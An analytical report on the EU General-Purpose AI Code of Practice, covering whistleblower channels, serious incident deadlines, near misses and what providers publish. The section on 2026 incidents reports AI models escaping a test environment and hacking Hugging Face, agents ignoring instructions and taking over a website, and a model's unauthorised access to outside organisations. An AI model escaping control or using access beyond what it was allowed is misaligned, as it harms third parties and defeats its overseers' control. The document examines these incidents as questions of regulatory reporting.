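Losing the seven-day and three-month deadlines probably mattered little, because the Directive already contains them. The third draft's sentence on retaliation mattered more, because it protected people and reports that the Directive leaves out. It was also short and put almost no burden on an honest company. The chairs turned that promise from a commitment into an example, and dropped the duty to tell staff about the AI Office's channel.

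The chairs of the three safety groups gave no public reason for the change in the final text. In a statement issued with the code, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, they named whistleblower protection as one of the "legal gaps" that remained. They asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated channel that would allow anonymous reports and give workers the same rights as national channels do, including deadlines for a response, options for going public and clarity about trade secrets. They also wrote of "challenging legal constraints" on the chapter as a whole, which may have included limits on what a code could promise workers.

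### The AI Office's reporting tool

The Commission opened the channel on 24 November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, it is for people with a professional connection to providers of general-purpose AI models, or of other AI systems that the AI Office supervises. They can write in any EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. A secure inbox lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who the person is. (A separate channel for companies that build on somebody else's model is not anonymous, and the European Commission directs eligible insiders to the whistleblower tool instead.)

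According to Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the AI Office confirms receipt of a report within seven working days and tells the person who sent it within 14 whether it can handle the case. It reports on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. These deadlines are similar to those for national authorities, as the chairs had asked.

AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) called the launch "excellent news" and said the channel was the first of its kind in the world. AIWI had advised on the drafting of the channel's policies, so its view was not independent. It praised the channel because only three staff members receive the reports, and they need the whistleblower's consent to pass on identifying information. The AI Office also accepted the confidentiality standards that the Directive sets for national authorities,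 which AIWI said no other EU-level body had done. Insiders had told AIWI that they wanted an established place to take their concerns, and one hoped to feel certain that sharing information there was "both authorized and appropriate".

AIWI also warned that people who used the tool to report AI Act breaches were not yet protected from retaliation. Until August 2026, the Commission relied on confidentiality to keep them safe. Confidentiality works less well in a small team. If only five people saw a test result, their employer may guess who reported it, however careful the officials are. AIWI added that the AI Office had yet to prove it could act on reports, and advised insiders to see a lawyer before sending anything.

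The legal position improved on 2 August 2026, but the AI Office still invites reports that the Directive does not protect. The Commission welcomes information about possible breaches and "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". The AI Office may listen carefully to someone who reports such an activity without reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of EU law, but that person may have no protection against their employer. The third draft would have closed this gap for systemic risks.

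People outside the EU can also use the tool, but doing so does not give them EU protection. AIWI suggested that some Americans could qualify under the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme if their information showed that a company had materially misled its shareholders. This requires a separate procedure, and the programme is poorly suited to someone worried about a dangerous model rather than a false statement to investors. AIWI also expected California's attorney general to open a reporting channel under SB 53, the state's AI law.

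The choice of authority may still matter for workers in the EU. Before the tool existed, Koivula and Koch expected reports to national authorities to carry the strongest protection, because the Directive was written with those authorities in mind. They also warned that some countries might be late in adding the AI Act to their national whistleblowing laws. An employee who hears nothing from a national authority within the deadline may be entitled to go public. It is less clear whether the same applies when the AI Office doesn't respond, and an employee who goes public without that right could lose protection altogether.

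### Companies' own policies

AIWI also expected the tool to improve companies' internal channels, because a company that does not want its staff to go to a regulator has a reason to listen to them first. It said companies would need to tell employees that the tool exists. The Directive requires companies to give staff in the EU clear information about external reporting, so they would have to tell those staff about the tool. Measure 8.3 does not require signatories to tell staff outside the EU.

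The code also does not require signatories to publish their whistleblowing policies, since a website is only one suggested way of making the policy available to workers. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, a month before the first draft of the code, so the code did not prompt this.

Publishing a policy lets job applicants and outside lawyers check what a company has promised. A policy that protects only reports of illegal conduct gives the engineer worried about biological weapons no more protection than the Directive does. A policy modelled on the seventh example would also cover lawful but dangerous decisions, reports to foreign authorities such as the AI Office, and staff in every country where the company operates. Signatories are free to adopt such a policy and can copy the existing wording.

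## Reporting serious incidents to the authorities

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires a provider to keep track of serious incidents involving its model, document them, and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures. The provider must also report them to national authorities where appropriate.

The Act supported serious incident reporting more explicitly than any of the other demands, and the chairs recorded broad agreement on this commitment after the first and second drafts. The dispute was therefore about which events count as serious incidents, how fast a company must report them, and in how much detail.

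### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
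- serious harm to property or the environment.

The item on fundamental rights doesn't include the word "serious", so read literally it could cover the unlawful use of one person's data. The list also doesn't mention hacking, so a hack counts only if it leads to one of the four results. That limit became important in 2026.

A bigger difficulty is that the definition covers AI systems, meaning finished products, while Article 55 binds the providers of models. Suppose a hospital uses a product built on another company's model, the product recommends the wrong dose, and a patient dies. The product's maker can look up what happened, but the model's provider handled one request among millions and may never hear of the death. It may also be unclear whether the model or the product was at fault.

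In the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs asked whether the code should use the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, in Article 3(49), or one better suited to models. They also asked when a model should be judged to have led to an incident indirectly. They never wrote a separate definition. The second draft adopted the Act's definition unless the AI Office issued other guidance, and under the final text's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation.

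### The first two drafts

Under Measure 18 of the first draft, signatories would set up processes and designate staff to identify, document and report serious incidents and near misses "as far as they originate from" their models. A near miss is a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories would also define in advance the corrective measures they might take after an incident and explain when they would take them. The chairs asked what those measures could be, and what would suit providers of open models, who cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

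Sub-Measure 20.4 of the first draft would also have had signatories notify the AI Office if they had "strong reason to believe" that a substantial systemic risk might materialise. This could have covered a danger that had not yet led to any incident. The second draft's commitment on notifications still mentioned such warnings, "where appropriate", but the third draft's did not.

Commitment 17 of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed what a report should contain: the dates of the incident, the harm, the chain of events, the root cause, the model, the evidence of the model's involvement, the company's response, and any action it recommended to the authorities. A company could note that it did not yet have some of this information. If it had already reported the incident under another law, such as the EU's cybersecurity directive NIS2, it could send that report instead.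 The company would keep its records for at least 12 months.

The chairs set no deadline. They explained that undue delay depended on how serious the incident was, whether it was ongoing, and whether the AI Office or anyone else could respond to it. The criteria are sensible, but each company would have applied them to its own incidents.

Signatories would also focus on incidents that were "more feasible to identify". The chairs' examples covered every part of the legal definition except infringements of fundamental rights. The chairs had a practical reason for leaving these out. Someone who loses a job opportunity because of a biased model rarely finds out, and the model's provider knows even less. Signatories would still have had to report any infringement they came across, but they would seldom have come across one if they made little effort to look.

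After the first draft, signatories were only "encouraged" to report near misses. The chairs explained that the first draft had been inconsistent, because the sub-measure mentioned near misses and the main commitment did not. They chose this weaker option over adding near misses to the commitment, which would also have removed the inconsistency.

### From "undue delay" to fixed deadlines

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* introduced most of the final timetable. According to the chairs, participants agreed that the timelines needed clarifying and might need to differ between incidents. Some also objected to the passage about incidents that were easier to identify. The chairs removed that passage and adapted Article 73 of the Act for the code. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The chairs also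 gave infringements of fundamental rights the same 15-day deadline as serious harm to health, property or the environment, and extended record-keeping to 36 months because participants found 12 months too short.

Commitment 9 of the final Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald and colleagues, sets these deadlines for the initial report:

| What the model's involvement led to | Days after the company becomes aware of that involvement |
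|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights (the model's parameters) | 5 |
| Death of a person | 10 |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, infringement of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 |

A company has twice as long to report a death as to report the theft of a model. This is probably because the authorities can still limit the damage from a stolen model or a failing power grid, for example by warning others, while they need the report of a death mainly to find its cause.

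The initial report covers the basic facts, the company's response and its recommendations to the authorities, while the root cause analysis can come later. Until the incident is resolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks, and it submits a final report within 60 days of resolving it. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. The company keeps its records for at least five years. Signatories recognise that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report.

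Some of the changes between March and July favoured companies. The third draft required them to report "immediately" and no later than the deadline, but the final text has only the deadline. The deadline for reporting serious non-fatal physical injuries was extended from ten days to 15.

Other changes made the rules stricter. In the third draft, a suspected link between the model and the harm was enough to require a report for some types of incident, but not for disrupted infrastructure or cybersecurity breaches. In the final text, reasonable suspicion is enough for all four groups of incidents. The chairs also turned two suggested ways of finding incidents into duties. Signatories must check outside sources, such as media reports and incident databases, and must tell users and companies that build on their models about any direct channels for reporting incidents. In the hospital example,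 these duties make the model's provider more likely to hear of the death.

All the deadlines for initial reports apply "save in exceptional circumstances", which the chairs did not define.

| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial report | Without undue delay | Without undue delay, depending on the incident | 2 to 15 days | 2 to 15 days |
| Updates | Not specified | As appropriate | Every four weeks | Every four weeks |
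| Final report | Not specified | Not specified | 60 days after resolution | 60 days after resolution |
| Records kept for | Not specified | 12 months | 36 months | Five years |
| Near misses | Processes to report them | Reporting encouraged | Known ones included in the report on a later incident | An example of the patterns to include in that report |
| Infringements of fundamental rights | Not mentioned | Left out of the incidents to focus on | 15 days | 15 days |
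| Corrective measures set in advance | Yes | Moved to the commitment on the Framework | Not in the commitment on incidents | Not in the commitment on incidents |

### An example: stolen model weights

Suppose a signatory learns on 2 March 2026 that its model was involved in a theft of model weights, and resolves the incident on 20 May. Its timetable is:

- 7 March: initial report, five days after the company became aware;
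- 4 April: first update, four weeks after the initial report;
- 2 May: second update;
- 19 July: final report, 60 days after resolution.

The deadlines for updates are counted from the day the company files its initial report. If it files on 4 March and the incident remains unresolved, updates are due by 1 April, 29 April and 27 May. The company gains little by keeping an incident open to delay the final report, because it must keep sending updates.

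The deadline is counted from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so the date of the theft does not affect it. A report on 7 March is still on time even if the thieves copied the weights in January.

For cybersecurity incidents, the final text differs from the third draft, where the five days ran from when the provider became aware of the incident itself. If a provider discovers intruders in its network on 2 March but takes until 16 March to establish that they reached the model, the third draft could be read as requiring a report by 7 March. The final text seems to allow until 21 March, unless the provider had good reason to suspect the model's involvement earlier. The later start is fair when criminals use a model to attack somebody else, since its provider may hear about the attack in the news long before it learns which model they used. It is harder to justify when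 the provider is the victim, because a slow investigation then gives it more time to report.

### Near misses and the objection to reporting them

The third draft required a company reporting a serious incident to also include any known near misses that had preceded it. Microsoft wanted this requirement removed, arguing in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* that its scope was unclear, that the Act covers only confirmed incidents, and that companies should spend their limited resources on those.

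Microsoft had a point about the scope. Every day, people try to get dangerous instructions out of popular models and fail. Some of these attempts could count as near misses, situations in which a serious incident might have happened, and a company that reported them all would overwhelm the AI Office. Microsoft's legal argument was weaker against the third draft, which required companies to report near misses only as background to an incident they already had to report. Article 55 covers "relevant information about serious incidents", and earlier warning signs are surely relevant.

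Safety is also a good reason to collect near misses more widely. Near misses are much more common than disasters and often have the same causes, which is why aviation authorities collect them. An authority that hears only about completed incidents may not learn of a weakness in a model's protections against biological weapons until someone has exploited it.

The final text uses near misses in four places:

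- Under Measure 1.3, near misses that suggest a model's risks are no longer acceptable can oblige a signatory to reassess its Framework.
- Under Measure 2.1, a signatory takes near misses into account when it lists the risks its model could pose.
- Under Measure 7.6, near misses can be grounds for updating the Model Report.
- Under Measure 9.2, an incident report includes any patterns from the company's monitoring that are probably connected to the incident, "such as individual or aggregate data on near misses".

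Measures 1.3 and 7.6 also apply to near misses involving similar models, so a provider may have to act on a competitor's near miss. But no measure requires a provider to report a near miss that is not followed by a serious incident. If a customer used a model to plan an attack on a waterworks and the police arrested him the day before, the provider would have to consider whether its risk assessment was still sound. If it decided that it was, it would not have to tell the AI Office anything. These rules are close to what Microsoft asked for and clearly less strict than the first draft.

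### What happened to corrective measures set in advance

Some respondents thought the first draft's provision on response readiness belonged in another part of the code, so the chairs moved it to Measure 4.5 of the second draft, under the commitment on the Framework. Commitment 9 of the final text requires signatories to report what they have done or intend to do in response to an incident, but not to decide in advance how they would respond.

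Other measures partly cover this. The Framework must describe, in general terms, which safeguards a company would need at each level of risk, and the company must make someone responsible for managing its response to serious incidents. But a description of the safeguards for a more capable model does not tell staff whether to shut down the current one if they discover a theft.

Executives will find it hard to withdraw a profitable model during a crisis, and a plan written in advance would have given the AI Office something to hold them to. Many of these plans would probably have been vague, though, because incidents differ so much. The first draft's promise is best counted as dropped, although parts of its purpose survive elsewhere.

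### Does the public learn of a report?

The public usually does not learn of a serious incident unless the company, a journalist or the Commission reveals it. Signatories send incident reports to the AI Office and national authorities, which must respect the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the Act. The code's commitment to publish safety information covers only summaries of Frameworks and Model Reports.

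Confidentiality probably makes companies more candid, because a company that expects publicity has a stronger reason to argue that an event was not serious enough to report. But it also means that other providers may not learn of a weakness they share, and outsiders cannot tell whether a company met its deadlines. The AI Office could ease these problems by publishing yearly totals or anonymised accounts, but the code does not provide for either.

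### The Commission's template

On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a form for reporting serious incidents, with fields that match the information required under Commitment 9 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission said the form would promote consistent and transparent reporting (MLex, *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*, 2025). The law firm act legal wrote that one would expect the form to have a clear field showing whether a report was initial, intermediate or final (*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, 2025).

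A form can standardise what companies write, but it doesn't define which events are serious enough to report. The Commission had consulted on guidance about serious incidents a few weeks earlier, as announced in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (European Commission, 2025). That guidance is for high-risk AI systems, and its fourth paragraph expressly excludes the separate duty for models with systemic risk (European Commission, 2025).

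### The incidents of 2026

This gap began to matter in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped the test environment during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into some of the systems at Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

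In September, the press reported an earlier case from May, in which thousands of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had allegedly ignored instructions and taken control of a German website. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said OpenAI had sent the Commission an incident report, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). A day later, Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, questioned whether the Act had required OpenAI to file one.

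The same month, OpenAI faced the opposite complaint, that it had not formally reported an incident known as "RubyGems". A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) presents this as a breach of EU rules, but acknowledges that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported.

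Much of the uncertainty comes from the wording of the Act and the code. The code includes "cyberattacks" among the incidents to be reported within five days, which seems to cover a model that breaks into another company's servers if the breach is serious. Under Article 3(49) of the Act, however, the break-in counts as a serious incident only if it leads to one of four listed results. If the model copied personal data, it may have led to an infringement of data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. If it only explored the servers, it is harder to argue that a report is required. The AI Office could argue that signatories agreed to report serious cybersecurity breaches, but a signatory could reply that the Act's definition prevails and that the code cannot add to the law.

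Whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing is also disputed. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question in October, and Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers contest the Act's reach. Commitment 9 applies "along the entire model lifecycle", and a recital of the final text includes development before a model goes on sale. But the Act itself binds companies that place models on the EU market. A company could therefore argue that it doesn't have to report incidents involving a research model it never intends to sell, even though such a model may be more capable and have fewer safeguards than the models its customers use.

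Without waiting for an agreed answer, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the Hugging Face attack and about an Anthropic model's "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations. It did so because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Such requests can establish the facts of one case, but they don't clarify whether other companies have to report. The AI Office could settle that by issuing guidance for models on how serious an incident must be and whether the duty covers testing.

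## What providers must publish, and what only the AI Office sees

Signatories also give the AI Office their full Framework and a Model Report on each model, but the public sees at most a summary of each document.

When people argued about "transparency" in the code, some meant showing documents to the regulator and others meant publishing them. The chairs' first draft would have given the AI Office and the public much the same documents, except that companies could black out passages in the public copy. Their final text gives the AI Office a far more detailed report than the first draft described, but drops most of what that draft offered the public.

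### Publication in the first two drafts

Under Measure 22 of the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories would publish both their Framework and their Model Reports. The chairs argued that the science of assessing AI risks was still very young, so outsiders could help to understand and reduce them. A company could remove information if publishing it would substantially increase systemic risk, and commercial secrets if publishing them would do harm "disproportionate to the societal benefit". The second exception meant the company would weigh its own interest against the public's.

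Another provision required each report to include enough scientific detail for an independent reader to assess the company's methods. Together, the two provisions would have let a university researcher check how a company had reached its conclusions, unless it had redacted the relevant pages. CAIDP was asking for little more than this when it demanded published risk assessments.

The chairs asked when publication might increase risks, and how much it would burden companies that already published model cards or system cards (similar documents that also cover a model's tests and safeguards).

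Providers answered that publishing Model Reports was overly burdensome and went beyond the AI Act. The chairs wrote in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that they had "eased disclosure requirements" by letting companies remove commercial secrets of little benefit to society, but the first draft had already allowed this in almost the same words. The new concession was in Commitment 21, which let companies publish "similar documents (such as model cards or system cards)" instead of their Model Reports.

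This was a sensible way to avoid duplicate paperwork, but companies had always decided for themselves what to put in a system card. One of the second draft's "potential" KPIs partly addressed this by suggesting that the cards describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards. The KPIs also proposed that a company publish a new Framework within 15 working days of sending it to the AI Office, and its Model Report or a summary within five days of releasing the model in the EU. These deadlines would have allowed anyone to see when a company was late.

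### The third draft makes publication conditional

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* removed the deadlines along with the other KPIs. It also added the condition that signatories would publish information about systemic risks only "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation" of those risks.

The chairs acknowledged that publishing such documents was already common in the industry. They said they had added the condition "to better align with the AI Act". This answered the providers' legal objection. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not mention publication, so the code could require publication only as a means to that end. That reading of the Act is reasonable, but it does not explain why a company should assume by default that publication is unnecessary. The chairs could instead have kept publication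 as the rule and let a company explain why it would not help in a particular case.

The third draft still explained that publication was meant to improve public knowledge of the risks, society's resilience against them, and the chances of detecting them. A company could comply by publishing its Framework, with redactions, and either the Model Report or a summary covering its methods, results, safeguards and reasons for releasing the model. Any public copy had to describe the company's security measures in as much detail as possible without making them less effective.

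### The final text: summaries, if necessary

Samwald and colleagues kept the condition in Measure 10.2 of the final Safety and Security chapter, under which signatories publish summarised versions of their Framework and Model Reports, and of any updates, "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary of a Model Report includes "high-level descriptions" of the safeguards and the risk assessment results.

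The final code of July 2025 requires companies to publish less than the third draft of March 2025 did. The third draft provided for publishing the Framework itself, but a summary is now enough. A Model Report summary no longer has to cover the company's methods or its reasons for releasing the model, which an outsider would most need in order to disagree with the company. Companies can now remove sensitive commercial information without weighing the removal against the benefit to society. They also don't have to publish a Model Report summary for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer, or a Framework summary if all their models count as similarly safe or safer.

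| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Published | Published | Published where necessary | Summary, if necessary |
| Model Report | Published | Published, or a similar document such as a system card | Report or summary published where necessary | Summary, if necessary |
| Commercial secrets | Removed if disclosure would be disproportionate to the public benefit | Same | Same | Removed to protect them |
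| Deadline | None | 15 working days for the Framework, five days for the report or summary (potential KPIs) | None | None |
| Exemption for similarly safe models | No | No | No | Yes |

#### Who decides what is necessary?

Measure 10.2 does not name anyone to decide whether publication is necessary, so the company decides first. The word "if" lets the company conclude that it need not publish anything, and "insofar as" lets it choose how much to publish.

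Suppose a company finds that its safeguards against questions about biological weapons fail once in every 50 attempts, reports this to the AI Office and starts working on a fix. It could argue that it need not publish the finding, because it can assess and reduce the risk itself and the regulator already knows. But a business that has built the model into a product for laboratories might want to add its own filter, and biosecurity experts might want to know what to look out for. Under the third draft, they could have cited resilience and detection as reasons for publication, but the final text no longer lists those purposes.

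The company's reading would leave Measure 10.2 almost without effect, since a developer hardly ever needs the public's help to run its own tests. It would also make the exemption for similarly safe models pointless, because a duty that almost never applies needs no exemption. The glossary also supports a broader reading, since it counts all of Commitment 10, which includes this measure, among the ways of mitigating systemic risk. The AI Office would therefore have a good case against a company that released a clearly more dangerous model and published nothing about it, but a much weaker case if the company had published two vague pages.

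The AI Office can at least find out why a company published so little. Under Measure 10.1, signatories keep track of key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation, and must show them to the office on request. This seems to include any decision that publication would not help reduce a risk. Outsiders have no such right, so if a company publishes nothing, they cannot tell whether it used the exemption, judged publication unnecessary or broke its promise.

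There are good reasons to keep some of this information from the public. A detailed account of how testers got past a safeguard could help others do the same, and confidentiality may make companies more candid, as with incident reports. These reasons justify a separate public version with less detail, but not letting the company decide whether to publish one.

### When the AI Office gets the Model Report

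Under the first draft, signatories would send the AI Office their reports "ahead of the decisions they pertain to", in particular before a model's release. The draft also required these to be the same reports the company used for its internal decisions, so a company could not have given officials a more reassuring version than its executives saw.

Some respondents objected that this second rule was onerous and could make internal decisions worse. The chairs gave the example of a legal department insisting on approving research into systemic risks before it starts. They accepted the objection and dropped the rule in the second draft, requiring the report to include the reasoning behind the release instead. The objection had merit, because employees write less openly when they expect a regulator to read what they write. But without the rule, the AI Office has to trust that the reasons it receives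 are the ones that persuaded the executives.

The second draft also moved the deadline to the day of release and only encouraged providers to send the report two weeks earlier. Providers had worried that an earlier deadline might suggest they needed the AI Office's approval, a fear they had also expressed about outside testing. The third draft kept that deadline and dropped the encouragement.

In Measure 7.7 of the final text, the chairs allowed a further delay. If the AI Office considers that a signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory may provide its Model Report up to 15 business days late, "to facilitate the placing on the market" of the model, but it must provide an interim report without delay.

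For a model released on Monday 1 March 2027, the deadlines would be:

| Text | Full report due at the AI Office |
|---|---|
| First draft | Before the decision to release the model |
| Second draft | 1 March, with 15 February encouraged |
| Third draft | 1 March |
| Final text | 1 March, or 22 March with an interim report |

The interim report contains the company's justification for accepting the risks, an account of how it decided to go ahead, and any information that materially changes the general picture of AI risks. It does not have to contain the test results or the outside evaluators' reports. Officials could have the company's conclusion for three weeks without most of the evidence for it, while the public is already using the model.

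The delay applies only to the paperwork, which limits its importance. The company must still finish its full risk assessment before the release, and Commitment 7 requires it to create the Model Report by then. It is unclear, though, why a company would need three more weeks to hand over a finished report. The most likely reason is that internal approval takes time, but the AI Office could reasonably reject that explanation from a company that uses the delay for every model.

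Even if a report arrives on the day of release, officials cannot ask questions before customers get the model. The providers' fear of pre-approval had some basis, since a company might hesitate to launch while the regulator was still asking about a test. But the Act does not give the AI Office a veto, and the chairs could have said so while keeping the two weeks' notice.

#### What the office learns before a release

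The AI Office gets access to a signatory's Framework before the model is released. Under Measure 1.1, the signatory must confirm its Framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission of a model that meets the conditions for systemic risk, and at least two weeks before releasing that model. It must then give the AI Office access within five business days. For the release on 1 March, a company that confirmed its first Framework on the last permitted day would have to provide it by 22 February.

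The Framework contains the company's general rules and its estimates of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk any of its models has reached. These estimates give useful warning, but they provide little information about the particular model about to be released.

The early report in the third draft, which Microsoft opposed, would also have covered the risks a company had identified and any available test results. It would have been due within four weeks of the company notifying the AI Office of a model. If significant risks arose during development, the company would have updated the report at set milestones, though not more than once every 12 weeks. The final text has no such report, so the AI Office may know only a model's general type and the company's rules until the day the model goes on sale.

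The AI Office also lost automatic access to signatories' assessments of their own Frameworks. The third draft required signatories to provide these assessments within five business days of confirming them. The final text requires them to provide the Framework and its updates, but not the assessment. The assessment must now list any occasions on which the company broke its own rules, but the AI Office would probably have to ask for that list.

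### What the Model Report contains

The AI Office gained most in the content of the reports. The first draft asked for the results of the risk assessment, the effectiveness of the safeguards, any analysis of costs and benefits that the company had used to justify a release, and a review of the findings. Commitment 7 of the final text requires much more specific information:

- what the model can do and how the company developed it, including how it differs from the company's earlier models;
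- how people use the model or will probably use it, including to develop or test other models;
- how the company intends the model to behave, which topics it should refuse, and the system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user writes anything);
- a detailed justification for accepting each risk, with the safety margin and the conditions under which the justification would fail;
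- all relevant test results, how the company obtained them, and how they compare with human performance where possible;
- the limits of the safeguards, and the level of risk with and without them;
- how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

The conditions under which a company would no longer consider the risk acceptable are among the most useful items in the report. If a company writes that the risk is acceptable as long as the model can't complete a certain hacking task without help, officials know what would change its conclusion. If the model becomes able to do so, the company must update the report. The plans for the next six months also give officials some of the early information that the third draft would have provided.

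Officials get the random samples from each test and the full report, redacted only where national security laws require it. The chairs added that exception in the final text. It could matter for tests of nuclear or biological risk, because an American company may be unable to show European officials results that the US government has classified.

Signatories must also tell the AI Office about developments that could change the risks from AI more widely, such as a new training method or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow. Because the Office receives these reports from several companies, it could notice a trend before any one of them does. Smaller companies may give less detail throughout the report if they lack the capacity for more.

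#### Updates every six months

The first draft required companies to reassess a model on the market, and update its report, at least every six months. Participants disagreed about whether the second draft kept this requirement. The chairs removed the fixed interval in the third draft, so a company had to update its report only when it had reason to believe a material change had undermined its case for accepting the risks.

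Under the final text, a company must update its report when it has reason to doubt its earlier conclusion, and must provide an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. This is one of the clearest cases in which the final text is stricter than the third draft. With a fixed deadline, a company can't avoid a new assessment by failing to notice a change.

The company may skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed, if the company will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every identified risk. A company that replaces its best model every few months will therefore rarely have to provide this update. The rule matters more for a model that stays on sale for a year while the company gives it new tools or more computing power.

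If a provider deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an updated report, it must finish that report and the new assessment before customers get the new version. It then has five business days to give the AI Office access to the report.

Academics and civil society groups had requested a 100-person AI Safety unit. Long technical reports that arrive on the day of a launch are a good argument for it, because if nobody at the AI Office has had time to read a report, few people outside the office can make up for that.

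### The Model Documentation Form

The rules above apply only to models with systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) sets out separate duties that also cover other general-purpose models, unless those are open-source. Providers must document each model and may use a standard form. The form's three columns of boxes show whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities, or companies that build the model into their own products.

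Those companies receive their share of the information without having to ask. It includes a general description of the model's architecture, its intended uses, the kinds of training data, and the technical means of integrating the model. They can request further information they need to understand the model or comply with the Act, and the provider must normally answer within 14 days. The third draft had only required an answer "in a timely manner".

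The AI Office must request the information meant for it, stating the legal basis and purpose, and may request only what is strictly necessary for its work. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office. Some items are available only to authorities, such as the energy used to train the model and the reasons for the main design choices. Only the AI Office can get the exact number of parameters.

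The chapter requires providers to publish only contact information, which the AI Office and other companies can use to send requests. Signatories are "encouraged to consider" publishing the rest of the form. The code gives a journalist no right to find out how much electricity a company used to train its model.

CAIDP complained about this after the third draft, writing that providers only had to disclose "contact details" while meaningful information about data, models and outcomes was optional. This accurately describes the form, and the final text did not change it. It is less clear that the third draft had made things worse, since the first draft also only encouraged companies to consider publishing their documentation and did not mention contact details in those measures. The chairs were also following Article 53, which requires providers to publish only a summary of the training data.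 CAIDP's criticism therefore applies mostly to the Act, though the chairs could have more strongly encouraged companies to publish particular items, such as energy use.

Some other changes between the third draft and the final text favoured providers. They must keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after a model's release, whereas the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* counted the ten years from the model's withdrawal. Providers of models with systemic risk also no longer have to specify on the form where a model's architecture departs from standard designs, a requirement Microsoft had opposed, though under the safety chapter they must still keep a detailed description of the architecture for the AI Office.

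These documentation rules do not cover xAI, a developer of advanced models. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the company signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency duties.

### What signatories have published

Several signatories already published safety policies before the code applied to them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which sets companies' policies beside the code's measures, lists these versions:

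| Company | Document | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | 15 April 2025 |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 | 14 May 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | 20 August 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | 22 September 2025 |

Only the last two appeared after providers' obligations began on 2 August 2025. Meta, which refused to sign the code, published version 1.1 of its framework on 14 July, four days after the final text. Companies had already published such policies while the chairs were still arguing about whether publication could be required. The code is therefore unlikely to be the main reason companies publish them.

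It is also unclear whether a policy of this kind is the "summarised version" described in Measure 10.2. A company may give the AI Office a different, longer Framework, in which case only the AI Office can check whether the public policy is a fair summary. The connection is clearer for OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the public summary published in May 2026, nine months after the obligations began. Under the second draft's KPI, it would have been due within 15 working days of the AI Office receiving the full version. The final text sets no deadline, so outsiders can't say that it was late.

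The system card is still the closest public equivalent to a Model Report. OpenAI published one with GPT-5 in August 2025, covering the results of its safety tests, the work of outside testers and the main safeguards, which is at least as much as Measure 10.2 requires in a summary. But a reader can't tell what the company told the AI Office and left out of the card, or whether the AI Office received the full report on the day of release. The code doesn't require signatories to disclose when they use the 15-day delay.

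Researchers have already used what companies publish to study their safety practices. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* draws on the safety frameworks, model cards and other public documents of more than a dozen companies, and collects passages relevant to each safety measure in the third draft. These passages show what companies say they do, which is weaker evidence than an inspection, but they let outsiders see where one company promises less than its competitors. That comparison would be impossible if the companies published nothing.

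For now, the public sees more than the weakest reading of Measure 10.2 would require, but this depends on companies continuing a practice they adopted before the code existed. If a company began publishing much shorter system cards, the second draft would have given the AI Office a firm commitment to enforce. Under the final text, the AI Office would first have to show that the missing information was necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk.

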